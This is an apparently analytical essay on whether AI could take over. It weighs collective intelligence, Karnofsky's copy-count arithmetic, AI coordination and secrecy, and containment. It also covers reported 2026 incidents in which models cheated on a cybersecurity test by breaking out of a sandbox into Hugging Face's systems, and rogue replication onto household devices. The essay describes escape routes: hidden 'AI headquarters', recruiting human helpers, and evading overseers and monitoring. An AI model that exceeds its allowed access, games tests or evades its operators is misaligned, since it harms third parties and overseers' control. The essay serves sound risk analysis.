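In a short essay, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". If that's right, something with a better brain might dominate people as people dominate other animals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), instead credits cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits a body of know-how that no individual could have invented and adds a little to it. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They were intelligent, but they had been eating nardoo, a fern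 that the local people knew how to prepare safely and the explorers didn't.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the same idea against the argument for takeover. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of inherited knowledge and because institutions let huge numbers of people coordinate. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "nearly nothing".

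She adds that somebody twice as smart as everyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, because each person contributes so little to the total. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

This is a strong objection to anyone who infers "more powerful than society" directly from "smarter than any person". It's weaker against the idea that AI could become powerful, because an AI that has read much of what people have written is in a very different position from Alice. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. They might still lack skills that people learn only by living and working together. They might also lack money, legal rights or a job with authority, which people can withhold.

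Individual and collective intelligence may not be separable. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, suggests in *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another and plan together.

The economist Glen Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples. He also cited the Kaizen system in Japanese factories, where workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own part of it.

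Weyl thinks such systems depend on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's account of another of his lectures, a group without common knowledge can't coordinate even if its members privately agree. Weyl's example is the Chinese "50 Cent Army", which floods social media with distraction and division. If humanity's intelligence depends on common knowledge, an AI wouldn't need to out-think the whole group, because it could try to stop the group from forming.

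### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace also tests the takeover argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. The same reasoning implies that corporations will destroy the world or take control of it. They cause problems, but most people don't consider them a threat to human survival, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

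She accepts that there may be good reasons why corporations are less dangerous. The people inside them may hold them back, or corporations may not be smart or coherent enough. But she says that anyone making the argument about AI then has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

In his early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligent, because a single human brain does better than them in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

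Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system does in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to produce one response. Mailing a disk full of data has high throughput, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Corporations similarly get through far more work than one person can, but they can't react faster than the people inside them and usually react much more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control them. An AI could have both high throughput and low latency.

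Grace noticed the same slowness in her 2014 summary. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops, an employee can respond as fast as any other person. But the company used its larger intelligence months or years earlier, to work out training and procedures. Against a fast AI, humanity would likewise have to rely mostly on what it had prepared in advance.

Groups also gain less from numbers than one might expect. Miles built a simple model in which everybody suggests one idea and the group uses the best. The quality of each person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With those numbers, the best idea from a hundred people averages about 150, and the best from a thousand about 165. Miles left it to his viewers to work out the result for the whole human population. For eight billion people it is about 228. (The gains he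 reads off his own graphs are smaller, and would fit a standard deviation nearer 10.)

Going from a thousand people to everyone on Earth adds only about 63 points. An AI whose average idea scored 228 would match humanity's best idea.

The model favours groups by assuming that they recognise the best idea when they hear it. Miles's counterexample is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game of Go. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it pretty much won the game. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected it, just as the World Team passed over Bacrot's queen move.

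But the model also underestimates groups, because nobody in it builds on anyone else's idea. Building on other people's ideas is how cumulative culture works, and how a company designs a rocket that no single engineer could. Miles's numbers therefore apply better to finding one clever strategy than to a long research programme.

Even so, groups don't get smarter indefinitely as they grow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), the network scientist Petter Holme suggests that "collective stupidity" might now roughly cancel out collective intelligence, and he points to diminishing returns in academic science. He doesn't claim to have measured this effect. If he is right, large groups of AI agents could run into the same problem.

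### What did the proofs of autumn 2026 show?

Mathematics now provides more direct evidence than chess games and thought experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless most computer scientists are wrong about what computers can do efficiently. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). That makes the proof hard to dismiss as a patient application of existing methods.

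On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has plus signs. The determinant can be calculated efficiently. The proofs establish that the permanent can't be, at least using only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps grows too fast as the grid gets bigger. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now".

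In both cases, AI did something that a community of experts had failed to do for decades. In Ngo's terms, it beat a large group with a very large *t*. But it did so only on particular tasks, and his definition requires it to win on most.

Grace explained in 2022 how one AI could surpass all of humanity without an enormous lead in intelligence. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but none can solve a problem of difficulty 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it has surpassed everyone on that problem. The argument applies when success depends on an insight that people can't assemble from smaller contributions, but not to something like the Manhattan Project, where the amount of labour mattered.

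AI mathematicians also build on what people have done. When OpenAI released a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). The AI surpassed the experts partly by inheriting their knowledge, as one would expect from Henrich's account of human success.

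### Does this carry over to opponents who react?

A conjecture doesn't change when someone tries to prove it. An AI can make a million failed attempts at a proof and lose only computing time, and nobody needs to find out. It can also learn whether it has succeeded. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Mathematicians value answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao observed that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample, which an AI had found, but that anybody could verify it extremely quickly.

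No tool can check a plan to take over the world the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Miles makes a similar point about rockets. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but to tell from the blueprints that it will explode takes almost as much skill as designing one that won't. An AI that tested its takeover plan by trying it could alert the people it had to defeat. They might then shut it down or change the systems the plan relied on.

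Opponents who adapt can also cancel out an advantage. Grace imagines a world in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. But she also points out that competitive tasks often leave plenty of room for a stronger player to win. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol even though he responded to every move. However, Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo could play huge numbers of practice games against itself with a clear result each time, which an AI can't do against real governments.

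An AI can rehearse some parts of a takeover, though. To find a flaw in a program, it can attack its own copy and see whether it gets in, so hacking resembles mathematics in that the AI can check its own attempts. It can't test predictions of how a rival government will respond to a crisis in the same way, and there may be limits to how well any mind can make them. Grace compares such problems to weather forecasting, where chaos probably prevents even a very capable AI from predicting much further ahead than people can. Excellent results in mathematics are therefore better evidence that an AI could break into a computer network than that it could manage the political consequences.

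People would also have AI. Grace notes that an AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps not much faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. Similarly, a would-be AI conqueror might have to beat eight billion people aided by the second-best AI systems, if those systems stay on the human side.

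## Could AIs no smarter than people win by force of numbers?

AIs that can't outthink humanity might still outnumber it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes. He first summarised Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, then set it aside and assumed AIs with roughly human abilities. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

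Karnofsky left the question of motive for later posts. He asked readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. From there the argument has five steps:

1. Someone trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.
2. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained this one can run several hundred million copies.
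3. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run AI, until they rival humanity in numbers and wealth.
4. They get hold of computers that people can't switch off.
5. From there they build, seize or disable enough weapons to overpower everybody else.

No single copy of an AI has to be smarter than a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. Karnofsky compared the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet attacking our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find such an attack alarming even if the attackers were no smarter than we are.

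By Karnofsky's count, the first few hundred million AI copies would equal only 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, but people would still outnumber the AIs by more than ten to one. The AIs would become a majority only if they were free to multiply for a while.

### Where the several hundred million copies come from

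Computer scientists count the work of training or running an AI in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic. Karnofsky's calculation fits on one line:

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute one copy uses per second × seconds in a year)

He assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training could run about 317 million copies non-stop for a year.

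Both inputs are adapted from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck in AI progress. She estimated how much of it transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers could afford that much.

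Karnofsky wanted an example set fairly soon, around 2036, so he departed from Cotra's central estimates. His training run is about ten times as large as she expected to be possible by then, and he assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. These choices greatly affect the number of copies. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, puts the compute needed to run the report's human-level AI at 10^16 FLOP per second. With that figure and the same training run, the number of copies falls from 317 million to about 3 million.

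Karnofsky nevertheless said that Cotra's central assumptions would give him more copies. This is because an AI that takes more compute to run usually takes much more to train. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post offered the rule of thumb that the compute used to train a model on a body of text is enough for the model to write about that much text again. If a developer doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from, each token takes twice as much compute, but the training run takes four times as much. The training compute is then enough to produce twice as many tokens, and therefore to run twice as many copies.

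The same commenter expected this growth to stop once developers ran short of training text. The AI population would then level off, while the quality of its work kept rising. Training on data from simulations could remove that limit.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom but considers its main forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. Karnofsky's inputs were for a hypothetical AI in 2036, and estimates for real models can now replace them.

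### The same calculation with real models

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less than the run Karnofsky imagined. It produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that running GPT-5, another 2025 model, takes between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token.

Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work is harder. Epoch AI tried two methods. The first is based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on the tokens GPT-5 uses to do the same work. It typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so matching a full day could take up to 8 million.

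With values from the middle of these ranges, say 300 billion FLOP per token and 1 million tokens per day of work, Grok 4's training compute would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^15 tokens, or 1.7 billion days of work. At 250 working days a year, that is nearly 7 million years of full-time work. The most favourable values give 83 million years and the least favourable about 400,000.

This range combines one company's training run with another company's running costs. It also ignores that chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one. Accounting for that would lower the result.

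Karnofsky's copies never sleep, so his 317 million would do about 1.4 billion years of full-time work, some 200 times the new middle figure. The gap would be ten times wider if running each copy hadn't also turned out to take less compute than he assumed. The gap may not last long, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, somebody would do a 10^30 FLOP training run in about 2030, several years ahead of Karnofsky's date.

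AI companies also have far more chips than any one training run uses, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of agents from hardware. They projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, then calculated how many chips it would allow and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The result, as reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, was 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future, considers only one leading company and expects it to run fewer AIs that are much faster and more capable.

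| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One imagined training run of 10^30 FLOP | About 300 million copies for a year |
| The same calculation with 2025 inputs | Grok 4's training run | 400,000 to 83 million years of full-time work |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million workers (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, top models | Chips made with memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | Working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees |
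| Li and Bye, cheaper model | The same | Working hours of 8 billion full-time employees |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute, late 2027 | 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed |

The table's figure for OpenAI is out of date. Epoch AI assumed that the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, for running models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, roughly half of them for running models. That would raise the estimate of 7 million to about 13 million, which is just as uncertain. Software has also improved. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times.

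These are counts of hours, and an hour of an AI's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's 7 million workers can do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025, whereas Karnofsky's argument requires remote employees who can take on any job. But if AI reaches that level in the next few years, the hardware to run tens of millions of copies will probably already exist. The premise about numbers looks sounder now than when Karnofsky wrote, because it depends much less on guesses about the brain.

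### What the AIs would need besides numbers

A hundred million skilled AIs would be harmless if they all did their jobs. To take over, they would need a shared goal, a way to coordinate without people noticing, computers that nobody could switch off, and a way to turn office work into physical power.

Karnofsky wrote most about how the AIs could keep their computers safe. If people realised that AIs were trying to defeat them, they could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. So the AIs would need what he called an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and make plans in safety. Human allies might rent one for them because the AIs paid them, threatened them, or promised to treat their friends well after winning. On paper the property would belong to a person, so the authorities might see nothing odd about it. Or the AIs might take over a company's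 servers and fake evidence that they were still working for the company. Later, a headquarters might be so well armed that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Very little of this takes more than human cunning, since criminals already hire front men and hide money. But the AIs would have to escape the limits their operators set and avoid being brought back under them.

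Karnofsky thought that running only a few human-level AIs could be even more dangerous than running many, because the world would be full of idle computers. He borrowed Carl Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An escaped AI could copy itself onto rented machines with little competition, whereas if AIs already filled the world's computers, it would have to outbid or hack them.

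Physical power is harder to get than computers. AIs might get it by taking control of existing drones and robots, but robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). A population of AIs could therefore double long before its supply of robots did.

### Could millions of AIs keep a secret?

Karnofsky gave coordination only a footnote. The AIs would have many options, he said, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another.

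A commenter on LessWrong thought AIs were unlikely to unite against people, because companies would use other AIs to watch the ones they run. Karnofsky replied that this assumed companies would have powerful techniques for making AI behave as intended, and that there is no consensus that such techniques will exist.

The commenter answered that the point didn't depend on how easy those techniques are. If AIs plot by email, a human could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, or the company's overseers might read the mailboxes. More generally, any method AIs could use to check one another's intentions would also help people check them, so a story shouldn't make plotting easy and oversight hard without explaining the difference.

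If AIs could prove their loyalties to each other by showing their inner workings, their owners could run the same check first, because they have those workings on their own computers. So if AIs can easily trust each other, people can probably also tell which AIs to trust.

AIs might still coordinate without communicating. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to reason alike. If each copy independently decided to act on, say, the day a war knocked out half the world's data centres, they might all act that day, leaving overseers no messages to intercept. But the copies would need to communicate to divide up tasks, such as renting a building and disabling the alarms.

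Copies might not share an aim either. One reader argued that a million copies with internet access amount to a single mind, but that holds better for some goals than others. An AI that wants the world to have excellent bridges may not care which copy designs them, but if each copy wants *itself* to keep running, the copies are rivals for the same computers. Another reader pointed out that anyone running a vast number of AIs would probably want different kinds for different jobs.

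Large numbers also make a plot harder to hide. If 300 million copies joined and only one in a million warned a human, there would be 300 warnings. The AIs could limit the plot to a few thousand members, but then they would lose the advantage of numbers until the fighting started, and they would have to guess which side the rest would take.

Warnings help only if people believe them. If one copy in ten thousand raised a false alarm, people would receive 30,000 false warnings along with the 300 true ones. To tell them apart, people would need to look for reports that agree on checkable details, such as the address of a rented building.

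Developers can test for this kind of loyalty by posing as one copy and inviting another to join a conspiracy. If the AI agrees, the developers have reason to worry about every copy of that model. If it refuses or reports the offer, it may be unwilling to conspire, or it may have recognised the test.

Both sides of this argument appeal to history. One LessWrong commenter described the AIs as a population of slaves and wrote that "historically, slave revolts fail". The commenter added that billions of AIs would need some sort of government, which people could target. Karnofsky preferred to compare the AIs to people in civil wars and revolutions, who wait quietly and then start fighting soon after they see a chance to win together. Neither comparison fits well. Rebellious slaves rarely ran their masters' communications, as AIs might. But no slave owner could record every word a slave wrote,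 or restore a rebel to his state a week earlier, as people could with AIs.

Coordination is difficult even when nobody has to hide it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that AI will transform the economy only when agents can coordinate well enough, and that tests of single agents don't measure this ability. If so, a hundred million agents that can't yet run a large company together could hardly run a secret war. But companies have a strong reason to make their agents better at teamwork, and that skill would be just as useful for a conspiracy.

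### Many AIs with many owners

Even if one company's AIs conspired, other companies and governments would have their own AIs. On this view, a balance of power would protect people, much as it stops any one country from conquering the rest.

Today's computing power is spread widely enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the total. A plot that spread through those five companies' systems could reach most of the world's AI chips, regardless of who was renting them. But having so few owners could also make it quicker to cut off a rebellion.

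Karnofsky replied that the balance of power doesn't help if AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. His reply is correct, but he assumes that the AIs would side together against people, while someone who expects a balance of power expects some of them to fight for people.

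Several readers asked Karnofsky why AIs that disagree with humans would agree with each other. One added that hostile AIs would need human helpers and would have to compete for them. Another answered that AIs with conflicting goals could still form a coalition if each expected to gain from it, as people do. Karnofsky accepted that whether AIs would work together was a separate question, which his post didn't try to settle. He added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if the main protection against catastrophe was that many AIs, each wanting to defeat humanity, couldn't agree to do it together.

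The worry that AIs could win by force of numbers is fair if every AI is hostile, but weaker if some are loyal. Whether some stay loyal depends partly on why the others became hostile. If one company's mistake made its AIs misaligned, its competitors' AIs may be fine. But if the cause is a training method that everybody uses, all the AIs could go wrong in similar ways, and dividing them among many owners would offer little protection.

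Competition also makes waiting risky for a hostile AI. A LessWrong commenter argued that it can't stay quiet for a decade, because people will meanwhile build other AIs that may strike first. On this view, it has to move early, when it is weak and people are likely to notice. A second commenter thought ten weeks of quiet preparation would be enough. The first replied that the AI might infiltrate every computer on Earth in that time, but it would still need robots to keep the power stations running once the people were gone. This is a good argument against an early attempt to exterminate people, but a weaker one against a takeover that leaves them at work.

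### Would the AIs gain more from trade than from war?

Some people doubt that capable AIs would want a war, even if their goals had nothing to do with ours, because wars are risky and destructive. AIs that are much better than people at most work could get rich by selling their labour, and by then people would be too weak to threaten them. AIs would also benefit from secure property rights, since newer models will eventually make each of them obsolete. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be 80 one day, and AIs that expect to become obsolete might want the same protection.

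A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Let *s* be the share of the world's resources that the AIs expect if they keep the peace. Let *p* be their chance of winning a war and *d* the share of everything that the war would destroy. If losing leaves them with nothing, war pays only when:

*p* × (1 − *d*) > *s*

Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of all resources and the winner would take the rest. AIs that expect half the world's resources in peacetime should fight only if their chance of winning is above 56 percent. If they expect 95 percent, they shouldn't fight even if they are certain to win. But AIs that expect only 1 percent have a reason to fight even if their chance of winning is about one in ninety.

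At present AIs own nothing, and the company that owns a model keeps what it earns. The argument for peaceful trade therefore assumes that people will let AIs own property or give them something else they want, and that the AIs will trust people to keep the bargain. Competition could also ruin the bargain, because anyone who can train another AI can undercut the first one's wages.

AIs might also keep the peace only until nobody could punish them for breaking it. They could respect one another's property and still take ours, since a rule that protects all AIs needn't protect people. Historically, when a much stronger people wanted a weaker people's land, they often took it, even when they were divided and some of them were allied with the weaker side. One LessWrong commenter noted that conquerors have often spared the defeated for their labour, and that AIs with good enough robots wouldn't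 need ours.

So peace looks most secure when the AIs already expect to own nearly everything. People might then be safe from attack and even richer than they are now, but they would own only a small part of the economy and might have little say in how AIs ran the rest.

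## How many people does an AI have to outwit in order to escape?

Before AIs could form a secret population, they would have to escape from the people who run them. A single organisation sets the limits an AI has to get past, so the AI has to outwit only that organisation's staff, not all of humanity.

Sometimes nobody is monitoring the AI. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that the company carefully monitors agents working on its coding platform but tests models on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. Anthropic disclosed in April that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access. The company found out after the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

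An AI also has to get past the security that people built in advance, which may represent years of work. But it needs only one gap, and the same employee said it is impossible to patch everything "that a creative AI can do". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, puts more of the blame on the barriers. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most dangerous systems from the internet, while AI companies use sandboxes that she calls "notoriously insecure". If she is right, some escapes are better evidence of weak barriers than of a clever AI.

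### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to one highly capable, unreleased research model. Nobody thinks this model could outwit all of humanity, yet it got past the defences of two companies, so an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to escape.

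The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. According to Booth, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and took information that helped them score higher. OpenAI at first treated the episode mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A model that is after a test score has little use for lasting power over anyone. Still, the break-in is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts, because the test had nothing to do with harming Hugging Face, but breaking in helped the models get a good result.

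The immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

The July incident was not the only case, which makes it hard to dismiss as a freak accident. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and notified dozens of outside organisations, although the Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case it had found. However, Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous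 activity, for the test. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a model would do this with its usual safeguards on.

The defenders had AI too. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI help, then used AI agents to work out in hours what the intruder had done, which it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Hugging Face removed the intruder without knowing whose AI it was, which OpenAI disclosed five days after Hugging Face went public. But the intruding agents had been active over a weekend before they were removed, and a faster or more ambitious AI could do a lot in that time.

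### Does mathematics rule out containment?

Better barriers might have held these models. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a famous result from the theory of computation to argue that no barrier can be guaranteed to hold a superintelligence.

Under one definition, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that can always correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

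Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do something that sounds easier, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. The link between harm and halting takes only a few steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
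3. The new program gets to the harmful part only if *T* stops, so it harms people if *T* stops and doesn't if *T* runs forever.
4. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell us whether *T* stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can tell us this in every case, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and can take input as complex as the state of the world. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, if we ignore the limits of its memory, so there is no perfect harm checker for laptops either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that one of them won't start a nuclear war, and for practical purposes they are confident that none will. The paper's claim is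 only that it is "not obvious" we can be equally confident about a superintelligence. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do rather than from the theorem.

The theorem also allows for an imperfect checker that is safe to use. Such a checker could sort programs into "harmless", "harmful" and "don't know", and always be right when it gives one of the first two answers. An operator who ran only the programs marked "harmless" would never run a harmful one. This strategy fails the article's definition of containment because it also blocks some harmless programs.

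We can't learn much about a particular program from a result about all programs. A program that prints "hello" and then stops obviously stops, despite Turing's proof. The article gives a more interesting example, the "busy beaver", which is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 there were still about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states, that nobody had proved would run forever. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by finding arguments that worked for the particular programs.

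Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say engineers can prove correct behavior only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty would be far too complicated for such a proof. That is true of the AI, but its container can be much simpler. An engineer may be able to prove that a small program lets nothing out of a computer except typed answers, even if nobody understands the AI that types them.

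The engineer can't prove that the answers are safe to act on. Bostrom thought that even a very narrow communication channel couldn't be guaranteed safe, since the AI might use it to persuade somebody to let it out. So a well-contained superintelligence might have to outwit only the people who read its answers, possibly just one person.

### What an escaped AI would still need

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which a capable model gets out of its developer's control through a leak, a theft or its own efforts. Copies of the model then acquire money and computers, make more copies, and avoid shutdown until there are enough of them to do serious damage. METR was writing about future models, and it found no decisive barrier to this scenario.

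For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The study wasn't quite an independent audit, because the companies could have pulled out without anyone being told.

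An escaped AI would first need computing power. The most capable models run on expensive chips, most of them in data centres whose owners track who uses them. A smaller model can run in many more places. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* and estimated that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap, internet-connected household devices. Nobody could switch off all the copies from one central point.

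GLM-5.2 and stronger models could already complete the whole process in a simplified test. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) highlights the study's caveats that the test was easier than real conditions, so its results are an upper bound, and that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

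Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. Suppose it takes three. One infected device becomes a million after 20 doublings, or 60 days, if nobody interferes. Now suppose that people clean up a share *c* of the infected devices in every three-day period. Then:

infected devices after three days = infected devices now × 2 × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 40 percent, the population grows by only a fifth every three days and needs about seven and a half months to reach a million. If *c* is above 50 percent, it shrinks. People can shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. But this would be hard on household devices, because most owners never check them, and a few surviving copies could restart the growth.

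Income is a problem for any escaped AI that has to rent its computers. It could do honest work online, but it would compete with legal copies of the same or similar models, which customers can hire openly. That competition would push the price of the work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving little for growth. Crime might pay better, but it creates victims who call the police, and the AI would still have to pay a company that rents out computers and may want to know who its customer is.

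The AI would also have to stay hidden for much longer than a weekend. If the risk of discovery is 2 percent a day, an AI has a 96 percent chance of getting through a weekend unnoticed but less than a 3 percent chance of lasting six months. It would have to keep the daily risk below about 0.4 percent to have an even chance of lasting that long. Growth makes this harder, since every extra computer, payment and helper is something else that somebody might notice. An AI could keep the risk down by doing almost nothing, but then it wouldn't get any closer to power.

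Finally, an escaped AI can send messages, move money and operate networked machines, but it has to hire, trick or threaten people to do most physical jobs. Any of them can become suspicious or talk. To escape, the AI had to get past one operator's staff, but afterward it also has to deal with landlords, banks, police and its own helpers. It must fool more people as its plans get bigger.

### Amodei's warning about swarms

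The best-known warning about what an escaped AI might do came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described the agents in the July incident as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, which often keep working for their owners.

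Amodei was writing in September 2026, so he meant the period from March to September 2027. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1 percent of what the world produces in a year. He said it would keep increasing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He warned about what a swarm could do to computers and how much that might cost, but he didn't predict that the swarm would govern anybody.

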